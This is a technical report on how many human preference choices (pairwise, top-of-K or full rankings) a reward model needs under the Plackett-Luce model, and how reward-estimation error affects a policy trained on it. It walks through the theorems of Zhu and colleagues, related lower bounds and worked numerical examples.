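# How Many Human Choices a Reward Model Needs, and How Its Errors Affect the Resulting Policy

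## What does a choice among K alternatives reveal, and how is the learned reward judged?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. It works because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's preferences among responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Finally, they train the language model further so that its responses receive high rewards. In this last step the language model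 is called the "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks an action (here a response) in each situation (here a prompt).

People often write example answers for the first step too, but in the last step the policy learns about their preferences only through the fitted reward. Lambert puts the cost of collecting these preferences well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. It therefore matters how close a given number of choices brings the fitted reward to the one behind people's choices, and how much the remaining error worsens a policy trained on the fitted reward.

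In K-wise choice data, a person sees K responses to one prompt and either picks the best (a top choice) or puts them all in order (a full ranking). Labelers for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method many later projects copied, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once and record which one the user selects. Many text interfaces show just two responses. Some also ask how much better one is, but developers usually reduce that rating to a winner and a loser before training.

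Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat this as a statistical problem. The n prompts come from a fixed distribution ρ. For each prompt s, an existing model or mixture of models supplies K responses, and a person chooses among them or ranks them. No later state depends on the response, so theorists call this set-up a contextual bandit.

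### From rewards to choices

To learn a reward from choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the responses to prompt s are $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and r is the reward, then

$$P(a_i \text{ is the top choice}) = \frac{\exp(r(s,a_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(r(s,a_j))}.$$

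For a full ranking, the person makes a top choice, sets that response aside, makes a top choice among the rest, and so on to the end. Writing σ(1) for the index of the response in first place, σ(2) for the second and so on, the probability of the whole order is the product of the stages:

$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(r(s,a_{\sigma(k)}))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(r(s,a_{\sigma(j)}))}.$$

The last factor is always 1, since only one response is left. With K = 2, only the first factor matters, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption behind reward models for language models. The probability that $a_1$ beats $a_2$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ of the reward difference $z = r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2)$.

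Suppose three responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so a person picks A with probability 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090. The ranking A, B, C requires picking A first (0.665) and then preferring B to C (2.718/3.718, or 0.731), so its probability is 0.49. The probabilities of the other five orders range from 0.22 for B, A, C down to 0.024 for C, B, A.

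A single choice is thus fairly weak evidence, because one person in three picks something else even when A is a full unit ahead of its nearest rival. A comes before B in three of the six orders, and the probabilities of those three orders add up to 0.731, exactly the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B when the two appear alone. This consistency is useful for splitting rankings into pairs.

### What the choices leave open

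Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because each exponential is multiplied by the same factor $e^c$, which cancels between numerator and denominator. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 therefore produce the same choice probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, so no number of choices within prompts can show whether the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another. Comparing responses across prompts would help, and Zhu and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to that case.

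A high fitted reward doesn't show that a response is good, because choices only reveal how responses to the same prompt compare with each other. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may just be the least incorrect of those shown. This hardly matters for training a policy, because the policy also chooses among responses to the same prompt, and adding the same constant to all their rewards doesn't change which is best.

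The size of the differences between rewards affects people's choices, unlike the rewards' common level. Doubling the example's rewards to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of picking A from 0.665 to 0.867. Under this model, reward differences are log-odds, so a person picks a response 2.72 times as often as one whose reward is one unit lower. The unit of reward therefore depends on how noisy the choices are. If people pick more haphazardly, the fitted differences shrink, even if they care about the outcome just as much. Dividing all rewards by a "temperature", which Zhu and colleagues set to 1, makes this dependence explicit.

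### Where the model comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the axiom behind this formula, that the odds of picking one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. In the example, the odds of A against B are 2.72 to 1 whether or not C is available. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) connects the axiom to L. L. Thurstone's 1927 idea that a person perceives each item's value with random noise and picks the item whose value seems highest at that moment. If the noise is independent across items and follows the double exponential (Gumbel) distribution, Thurstone's process generates exactly the choice probabilities that Luce's axiom allows.

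This gives the exponentials in the formula a concrete meaning. For pairs, Yellott found that other noise distributions produce the same probabilities as the double exponential, and Luce had already tabulated how little the predictions differ under ordinary bell-shaped noise. Once people also choose among triples, the double exponential is the only noise distribution that fits the axiom. A researcher who moves from pairs to K-wise data therefore makes a more specific assumption about how people choose, which real people may violate.

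Yellott also gives a way to judge whether the claim is reasonable. If someone chooses among one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, and then among k identical copies of each, it seems fair to expect the same overall chance of coffee both times. Within Thurstone's framework, that requirement alone forces the noise to be double exponential. The intuition depends on multiplying all the drinks equally, so it doesn't justify expecting the same chance when only one drink is copied.

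Economists call the same top-choice formula "logit". They split the utility of an alternative into a part the researcher can model and a random remainder. McFadden proved in 1974 that the logit formula requires the remainder to follow this same extreme-value distribution, according to the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009).

The Plackett-Luce model takes the ranking half of its name from the statistician R. L. Plackett, whose 1975 paper *The Analysis of Permutations* defined probability distributions over all the orders of r objects, with up to r! − 1 parameters, and applied them to election data among other things. For three responses, that allows five free parameters. The Plackett-Luce model uses only two, the reward differences, so it can be learned from a moderate number of rankings. The basic model doesn't allow ties, but the generalization on RDocumentation's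 *PlackettLuce* page, for the statistical language R, does.

### Fitting a linear reward

A separate reward for every possible response would be hopeless, since nearly every response a language model writes is new. The theory needs some structure that carries over from one response to the next. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a).$$

Here φ(s, a) is a vector of d known features of the response in its context, and θ is a vector of d unknown weights. The features have norm at most L and the weights have norm at most B, so no reward can exceed LB in size. The weights must also sum to zero. For example, if there is one prompt and each response has its own feature, the weights are the rewards, and this rule fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to all of them. The true parameter θ*, which generated the recorded choices, satisfies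 both constraints on the weights.

The assumption that reward is linear in a known representation φ partly matches practice. A typical reward model is a language model whose final layer is replaced by a small linear one, which turns the last internal representation into a score. That representation corresponds to φ, and the final layer's weights correspond to θ. But the theorem holds φ fixed, whereas in InstructGPT, training the reward model could adjust the representation along with the last layer.

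With the reward in this form, the maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Equivalently, it minimizes the negative log-likelihood. For top choices, with $y_i$ the index of the response that the person picked on question i, this is

$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s_i,a_{i,y_i}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s_i,a_{i,j}))}.$$

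For full rankings, each question contributes one such term for every stage of the ranking:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s_i,a_{i,\sigma_i(k)}))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(\theta^\top\phi(s_i,a_{i,\sigma_i(j)}))}.$$

In the running example, the ranking A, B, C adds 0.72 to the sum under rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and 1.79 under equal rewards, where each of the six orders has probability 1/6. The fit therefore moves towards the first set of rewards when such rankings are common. Both functions are convex in θ, so any minimum a standard optimizer finds is a global one.

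For example, suppose 100 people each make a top choice among A, B and C, where each response has its own feature and the true reward differences between A and B and between B and C are both 1. The maximum likelihood estimate matches the predicted shares to the observed ones. If 60 people pick A, 30 pick B and 10 pick C, the estimated difference between A and B is log(60/30), or 0.69, and that between B and C is log(30/10), or 1.10. These errors are due to chance alone, and more people would reduce them at a rate that depends on n, K and d. If nobody had picked C, its estimated reward would have diverged to minus infinity, which is one practical reason for the cap B.

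### Three different errors

A fitted reward can be wrong in several senses, and theorems about one of them are easy to mistake for theorems about another.

One can ask first how far the estimated parameter $\hat\theta$ lies from θ*. The ordinary distance between the two lists of weights treats all directions alike, although the data may measure some directions well and others not at all. Zhu and colleagues therefore weight the distance by the data covariance. For K = 2, let $x_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in question i. The data covariance is the average outer product of these differences, and the weighted error is

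$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D} = \sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma_D (\hat\theta-\theta^*)}, \qquad \Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top.$$

For larger K the average runs over all K(K−1)/2 pairs within each question.

Multiplying out the square of the weighted parameter error gives the average of $((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top x_i)^2$, where each term is the squared error in a predicted reward difference. The weighted parameter error is therefore the root-mean-square error in predicted reward differences over the pairs that people compared. Worst-case prediction error is a far stricter measure because it is the largest error over every prompt and every pair of responses, including those that don't appear in the data.

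The weighted distance bounds the ordinary distance only if the data cover every direction. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance, the ordinary distance is at most the weighted distance divided by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. An eigenvalue of 0.01 makes this bound ten times the weighted distance, and an eigenvalue of zero gives no guarantee. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) have this factor in their bound for a method that hides individual labelers' preferences. They consider it too strong to assume that a finite sample covers every direction when there are many features, so they assume instead that the underlying population of prompts and responses does.

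The remaining error concerns the policy. The value of a policy π is the average true reward of its responses, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_{\theta^*}(s,a)]$, with prompts from ρ and responses from π. The best policy π* picks the response with the highest true reward for each prompt. The greedy policy $\hat\pi$ picks the response with the highest fitted reward. Its suboptimality is the value lost by trusting the fit:

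$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi).$$

The unknown constant for each prompt cancels in this difference, so suboptimality is well defined even though the absolute level of reward is not. The greedy policy is an idealization, because developers usually train language models with a KL penalty. This term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.

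Throughout this report, the "true" reward is the one that generated the choices. Lambert lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases in preference data. If labelers have that preference, the true reward has it too, and a policy with zero suboptimality will also favor longer answers.

A small example shows how the errors differ. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, with true reward −1, and that people compared A, B and C equally often but never saw D. The table gives three possible fitted rewards. Each response has its own feature, and the parameter error is the Euclidean distance between the fitted and true rewards after each list is shifted to sum to zero.

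| Fitted rewards for A, B, C, D | Parameter error | Root-mean-square error on compared pairs | Worst error on any pair | Lost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0, −2 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0, −1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0, 3 | 3.46 | 0 | 4.0 | 3 |

In the top row, every learned reward is twice what it should be, but the greedy policy loses nothing because A still ranks first. The middle row has less reward error by every measure, but the policy picks B and loses a full unit because the error affects the comparison that decides which response ranks first. In the bottom row, the learned reward fits perfectly on everything people compared, but the policy picks D, the worst response available.

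Lack of data about a direction is harmless when the responses the policy chooses between do not differ in that direction. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight (leaving aside the rule that weights sum to zero), but both have the same first feature, so even a huge error in its weight could not change which one the policy picks. With D, the missing direction does affect the choice, and more questions about A, B and C would not fill the gap. Zhu and colleagues prove that this sort of gap can persist at any sample size. In one problem with four possible responses, the greedy policy from the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

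## How many choices are needed to estimate the reward?

For pairwise comparisons, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Halving the error takes four times as many questions, and a reward with four times as many features needs four times as many questions for the same accuracy. Zhu and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 3.1. If the reward is linear, people choose by the Bradley-Terry model, and the caps L and B hold, then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

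$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

The left side is the data-weighted parameter error (the root-mean-square error on compared pairs), with a small extra weight λ on every direction (I is the identity matrix). C is a fixed number that does not depend on the problem. δ is the chance that people's answers are so unrepresentative that the bound fails. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% only raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9, so it has little effect on the bound. κ is the curvature constant, which has a large effect.

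λ belongs to the analysis and plays no part in the fitting. It can be zero if the compared pairs cover every direction in which the weights may vary. Otherwise Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²κ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal and so costs only a constant factor.

### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the noise in people's answers with the steepness of the likelihood around its optimum. With $x_i$ again the feature difference in question i, let $p_i$ be the true probability that the person picks the first response. Set $y_i$ to 1 if they do and to 0 otherwise. The gradient of the average negative log-likelihood at the true parameter is

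$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-p_i)\,x_i.$$

Each $y_i - p_i$ averages zero and is never larger than 1 in size, so the gradient is an average of n independent zero-mean vectors, which mostly cancel. Let G be its length in the norm weighted by $(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Since the variance of each $y_i$ is below 1, the expected value of G² is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_D\right] \le \frac{d}{n}.$$

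The bound depends on d because the trace has one term per direction, each at most 1. A concentration inequality for sums of this type then gives $G^2 \le C_1(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The next ingredient is curvature. Write g for the logistic function. The second derivative of the loss is

$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g'(\theta^\top x_i)\,x_i x_i^\top \;\succeq\; \kappa\,\Sigma_D,$$

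where κ is the smallest value that g′ takes over all the reward differences that L and B permit. The symbol ⪰ means that the loss bends at least as sharply as κΣ_D in every direction.

Now let Δ be the error $\hat\theta-\theta^*$ and walk in a straight line from θ* to $\hat\theta$. The slope of the loss along this line is $\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top\Delta$ at the start. At the end it cannot be positive, or a step back towards θ* would lower the loss and $\hat\theta$ would not be the minimum. In between, the curvature raises the slope by at least κ‖Δ‖² in the data-weighted norm. Hence

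$$\kappa\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_D} \le -\nabla\ell(\theta^*)^\top\Delta \le G\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}.$$

With λ = 0, dividing both sides by κ‖Δ‖ leaves an error of at most G/κ, noise divided by curvature. With λ > 0, one adds κλ‖Δ‖² to both sides. That quantity is at most 4κλB², since two vectors of norm at most B are at most 2B apart. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives an error of at most G/κ + 2B√λ, which is the lemma. (Zhu and colleagues compare the heights of the loss at the two points instead of its slopes, which changes only the constant.)

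The data covariance appears in the result because it appears in the curvature. If no compared pair differs along some direction v, moving the estimate along v changes no predicted choice probability, so the loss is flat in that direction and the answers cannot correct an error along v. The left side of the lemma weights the square of such an error by only λ. After dividing by λ, the bound on the error is never smaller than C times B, which is about what the cap on the weights already guaranteed. The lemma alone therefore cannot guarantee a good greedy policy.

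The d in the bound can also be larger than necessary. The trace in the proof equals the sum of μ/(μ+λ) over the eigenvalues μ of the data covariance, and Zhu and colleagues replace this sum with its upper bound, d. If a language model supplies 4,096 features but the compared responses differ almost entirely along 100 combinations of them, the sum can be close to 100.

The curvature step relies on the reward being linear in its parameters. When the reward is nonlinear, the second derivative of the loss gains extra terms that may be negative. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards therefore has an additional term under the root, which is proportional to the largest second derivative of the reward and does not shrink as n grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Guoxi Chen, Xing Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this term under two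 demanding conditions. The gradients of the reward differences must cover every direction in parameter space, which takes at least as many comparisons as the model has parameters. The cap B must also be small, and its permitted size falls as the number of parameters grows. Few fully fine-tuned reward models could meet the first condition, since a model with billions of parameters would need billions of comparisons.

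For linear rewards, Guoxi Chen and colleagues also replace the unspecified C with explicit numbers. If the data cover every direction and λ = 0, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With 100 features and δ = 0.05, the numerator under the root is about 146, so everything now depends on κ.

### The curvature constant

The derivative of the logistic function is g′(z) = p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is also the variance of the recorded choice, so κ is the variance of the most predictable comparison that the caps allow. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome reveals which response is better but very little about how much better.

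In the statement of Lemma 3.1, κ is 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), which is 0.197 at LB = 1 and 0.0066 at LB = 5. Because the bound multiplies n by κ², raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of questions by about 875.

This formula is a slip, and the true cost is far higher. Rewards lie between −LB and LB, so the difference between two of them can reach 2LB, for instance when one response's features point along θ* and the other's point the opposite way. The proof in Zhu and colleagues' appendix does use the range from −2LB to 2LB and arrives at

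$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2+\exp(-2LB)+\exp(2LB)}.$$

Their Theorem 4.2, on rankings split into pairs, has the same expression, and so does the later restatement by Zhang and colleagues. The version with LB would be right if all rewards lay in an interval of width LB, such as 0 to LB.

| LB | κ as Lemma 3.1 states it | κ from the proof | Chance of an upset at the widest gap | Questions needed, relative to LB = 1 |
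|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 12% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 35 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 1,800 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.000045 | 1 in 22,000 | 5.3 million |

The last two columns use the corrected κ. In the example with 100 features, the explicit bound gives about 53,000 comparisons for a root-mean-square error of 0.5 at LB = 1, and about 280 billion at LB = 5.

Much of that second figure comes from looseness in the proof, which combines the largest possible noise with the smallest possible curvature. For any one comparison, the two rise and fall together, because the variance of the answer and the curvature it contributes are both p(1 − p). As n grows, the distribution of the estimate approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is 1/n times the inverse of the curvature matrix. The expected squared error in the data-weighted norm is then at most about d/(κn),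 with one factor of 1/κ where the lemma has two. In the same example, this gives at most 3,800 comparisons at LB = 1 and 8.8 million at LB = 5. This bound still grows exponentially with LB, but more slowly than the lemma's.

### One reward for each item

Lemma 3.1 generalizes an older result about items that share no features. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) consider d items, each with its own unknown quality between −B and B, and n comparisons between pairs fixed in advance. This case is called "tabular" because the reward is a table with one entry per item. The feature difference for a comparison has a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The data covariance is then the Laplacian matrix of a graph whose nodes are the items and whose edges are the compared pairs, weighted by how often people compare them.

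Shah and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected squared error of order d/n in the data-weighted norm. They also prove a minimax lower bound, meaning that once n is large enough, every estimator has an error of at least order d/n for some set of true qualities. This holds for any choice of pairs, provided the graph is connected. So no method can improve on the dependence on d or n. Zhu and colleagues point to the same type of argument for why their lemma is optimal.

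"Optimal" here means optimal for a fixed range of rewards. The lower bound contains a factor proportional to κ, whereas the upper bound of Zhu and colleagues contains 1/κ². The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound grows exponentially with B, so the two theorems don't settle how much of the exponential dependence on B is unavoidable.

The ordinary Euclidean error is larger and depends on which pairs people compare. The best possible squared error is of order d²/n, which makes sense because n comparisons among d items give each item an average of only 2n/d appearances. Comparing all pairs equally often achieves this, and so does a star, in which every other item is compared with one common item. A path, in which items are compared only with their neighbors in a line, gives a much larger error, between d³/n and d⁴/n. This is because comparing the two ends of the line requires adding up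 all the estimated gaps between them, along with their errors. For 100 items, the upper bound for the path is about 2,000 times the bound for all pairs. In simulations by Shah and colleagues with a bell-shaped noise model and B = 1, the squared error fell as 1/n and, when all pairs were eligible, grew as d², as predicted.

Preference data for language models would make a disconnected graph of this kind, because people compare responses only within a prompt. Each prompt's responses would form a separate component, often with two nodes and a single edge. Without features shared across prompts, the rewards for each prompt would have to be estimated separately, often from one comparison.

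Shah and colleagues also compared choices with numerical scores, which seem to carry more information than the one bit in a choice. They found that the error scales the same way with n and d for both, so which is better depends only on how noisy each kind of judgement is.

### A top choice from several alternatives

When a person picks the best of K items, Shah and colleagues obtain the same rates, d/n in the data-weighted norm and d²/n in the Euclidean norm when the compared sets spread evenly over the items. K affects only the constant factor. They treat K as a small fixed number, citing advice from psychology to offer people no more than seven options. Their upper and lower bounds are too far apart to show how the constant changes with K.

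For a top choice, the curvature (second derivative) of the loss is a sum over pairs of alternatives, with each pair weighted by the product of the two alternatives' probabilities of being picked. When one alternative dominates, a top choice therefore contains almost no information about how the others compare. Suppose LB = 5 and a person sees one response with reward 5 and two with reward −5. The person picks one of the weaker two about once in 11,000 questions, and only those answers give information about which of the two is better. The weight on that pair is of order exp(−4LB), compared with exp(−2LB) for the most lopsided pairwise question.

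Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this kind of data in a different setting, inverse reinforcement learning. There, one infers a reward from how an expert behaves, without asking any questions. If the expert picks each action with Plackett-Luce probabilities, then every observed action is a top choice from the whole set A of available actions, and the same maximum likelihood method applies. Their Lemma 6.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

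$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{|A|^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\kappa^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \kappa = \tfrac12\exp(-4LB).$$

Here |A| is the number of actions. The data covariance averages over all pairs of actions, including actions the expert never took. The lemma concerns the long-run value of an action, which in a one-step problem is its reward.

For a choice among four pictures, |A|² is a moderate 16. But if we treat a human-written answer as the writer's top choice among all possible responses, the bound becomes too large to be useful, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. The same problem arises in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method in which the expert chooses among whole sequences of actions. Zhu and colleagues give what they describe as the first sample-size guarantee for this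 method, but it replaces |A| with the number of possible sequences, which grows exponentially with their length. They suggest that splitting each observation into pairwise comparisons could reduce this dependence.

### Is the exponential cost of a wide reward range unavoidable?

For some data sets, a cap on the rewards is necessary. Suppose half of the items have reward 5 and the other half −5, and people only compare items from different halves. After 10,000 comparisons of one such pair, there is a 64% chance that the weaker item has never won. A gap of 10 would then fit the data about as well as a gap of 12 or 20. No analysis of such data could recover the size of the gap, and Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows without limit if the rewards have no cap.

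Pairwise reward learning with linear features is logistic regression on feature differences, so results about logistic regression apply directly. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, note that some exponential dependence on the size of θ* is unavoidable if the features are assumed only to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve. Bounded features, as in Lemma 3.1, satisfy that assumption. When the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the dependence is only polynomial.

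The difference comes from questions where the two options have similar rewards. If feature differences are standard Gaussian and θ* has length R, the reward gap in a random question is Gaussian with standard deviation R. With R = 10, one option is far better in many questions, so the answer reveals little, but in about 8% of questions the rewards differ by less than one unit and the answer is informative. That share falls only as 1/R. Lemma 3.1 does not account for these questions, because κ describes the least informative comparison that could occur.

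Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, settle the Gaussian case up to constants. For R ≥ 1 and n at least a constant times Rd, the best possible Euclidean error is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{Rd}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{R^3}{n}}.$$

The first term is the error in the direction of θ* multiplied by its length, and the second is the error in the length itself. Maximum likelihood estimates the direction at the optimal rate, √(d/(nR)), which improves as R grows because stronger preferences are easier to detect. The length is harder to estimate, and the best known bound for maximum likelihood has a further term of order R²d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and Mazumdar attribute this term to a tendency to overestimate the length, and they construct a corrected estimator without it. Their evidence for this bias in maximum likelihood comes from simulations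 and from a limit in which d and n grow together. They have not proved it for finite samples.

Overestimating the length multiplies all reward differences by the same factor. This is harmless for a greedy policy but not for one trained with a KL penalty, because it makes the penalty weaker relative to the reward.

Nobody has shown that the feature differences of real responses are Gaussian enough for these results. Chardon and colleagues extend their results to other distributions that satisfy a margin condition, and find that when the features are coin flips, the behavior of maximum likelihood depends strongly on the direction of θ*. For example, if the reward depends on many yes-or-no features, their effects partly cancel, so many comparisons are close. But if it depends only on whether the answer to a sum is correct, and people always compare a correct answer with a wrong one, no comparison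 is close.

A well-known lower bound on prediction loss does not prove that the exponential is unavoidable when estimating θ*, though it is sometimes read that way. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) explains that, without further assumptions, the prediction loss of any method that returns a single θ within the cap can exceed the best achievable by at least the smaller of LB/√n and d·exp(LB)/n, up to constants. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) points out that this kind of lower bound, due to Hazan and colleagues, relies on data that do not follow the logistic model. When the data do follow the model and the aim is to estimate θ*, the length of θ* has a very different effect.

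*Logistic Regression* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2018) gets around the lower bound with "improper" learning, in which the predictions need not come from any single θ. This makes the dependence on the length of θ* doubly exponentially better. Improper learning would be useful for forecasting people's choices but less useful for training a policy, because training requires a single reward to maximize and improper predictions need not correspond to one.

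Another way to reduce the number of choices needed is to change which responses people compare. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies online training, where people judge new responses as the policy improves. In the paper, R_max is the width of the reward range, which is 2LB in the notation used here. To convert an error in a predicted choice probability into an error in reward, we divide it by g′ at the reward gap between the two responses. At a gap of 10, this multiplies the error by about 22,000. Many existing methods compare the current policy's response with one from the reference policy, and this gap widens as training succeeds. The new response then wins almost every time, even when it is far from the best one available.

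Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps the opponent strong by training a policy against a fixed opponent, making the result the new opponent, and repeating this about R_max times. Even against a weak opponent, a round of training produces a policy that is better by a constant amount, so the opponent eventually comes close to the best policy. Once the response under evaluation is at most one unit better than the opponent's, its shortfall from the best response is at most 20·R_max times the corresponding shortfall in win probability, so the factor is linear in R_max instead of exponential. The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after on the order of d·R_max⁷/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the reward class.

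This answers an open question, since earlier researchers had conjectured that the exponential might be unavoidable even online. However, the theorem assumes that choice probabilities are linear in d known features, whereas Lemma 3.1 assumes that the reward is. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is also larger than exp(R) until R is about 21, a gap at which the weaker response would win less than once in a billion comparisons.

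Mingyu Chen and colleagues tested the underlying idea on a language model with eight billion parameters, using another preference model in place of people. After three rounds of training on comparisons between the current policy's responses, the model beat its starting version 91.2% of the time. When training instead compared the current policy's responses with the starting version's, the model won 89.4% of the time.

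## How much does each further alternative add?

When a person ranks K responses, each further response adds nearly as much information as two more pairwise comparisons. When the person only picks the best one, each further response adds less than the one before, and the whole choice never gives more information than two comparisons. Both results follow from the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the true parameter. This information adds up across questions, so one question can replace two that each give half as much.

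### The information in one answer

Suppose that the K responses to a prompt have equal rewards and that their feature vectors are independent draws from a distribution with covariance matrix S. For a top choice, the information is the covariance of the features, with each response weighted by its probability $p_i$ of being the person's pick:

$$I_{\text{top}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^\top, \qquad \bar\phi = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\phi_i.$$

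With equal rewards, every $p_i$ is 1/K, so this is the spread of K draws around their own mean. Its expected value is (1 − 1/K)S, which is smaller than S because the draws lie closer, on average, to their own mean than to the mean of the whole distribution.

A full ranking is a series of top choices, from K responses down to two. Because the rewards are equal, the picks do not depend on the features. The responses left at each stage are therefore still independent draws, and the information from the stages adds up to

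$$\sum_{m=2}^{K}\left(1-\frac1m\right)S = (K-H_K)\,S, \qquad H_K = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K.$$

For K = 2, both formulas give S/2, so a top choice among K alternatives is worth 2(1 − 1/K) pairwise comparisons and a full ranking is worth 2(K − H_K).

| K | Pairs in the ranking | Worth of a top choice | Worth of a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.50 | 3.83 |
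| 5 | 10 | 1.60 | 5.43 |
| 7 | 21 | 1.71 | 8.81 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.78 | 12.34 |

The ninth response adds 1.78 comparisons to a full ranking but only 1/36 of a comparison to a top choice.

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs but gives only about as much information as 12 separate comparisons, because its pairs share random errors. In Thurstone's model, a person judges each response with some random error. Thirty-six separate comparisons would involve 72 of these errors, two per comparison, and they would mostly average out. A ranking of nine involves only nine errors, so if the person overrates one response, all eight of its pairs are affected.

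Unequal rewards lower the information in every format, since predictable answers reveal little. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, if the features are unrelated to the rewards, the top choice gives 0.98 times as much information as an evenly matched comparison, and the ranking gives 1.68 times as much. The three possible pairs average only 0.66 times as much, so the ranking still gives as much information as about 2.5 average comparisons, and the top choice as much as about 1.5. The ceiling on top choices also holds when rewards are unequal. Averaged over such features, a top choice has information $(1-\sum_i p_i^2)S$, which is always below S, the information in two evenly matched comparisons.

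Research on "battling bandits" leads to the same conclusion. Here an algorithm repeatedly offers people a subset drawn from N items, observes which ones they prefer, and tries to settle on the best item. The items share no features. In *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, Saha and Gopalan define regret in each round as the gap between the best item and the average of the items offered. They prove that if the algorithm learns only the winner of each round, its total regret over n rounds must grow at least as fast as N log n, however large the subsets are. If it learns the order of the top m items, their lower bound falls by a factor of m. They also give an algorithm that achieves this lower rate without ever offering more than m + 1 items at once, so offering more would not improve the rate.

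Saha and Gopalan, in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, found the same pattern for the number of questions needed to identify an item within ε of the best of N items. If each answer gives only the winner, this number is of order N/ε² for subsets of any size, including pairs. It is about m times smaller when each answer ranks the top m items.

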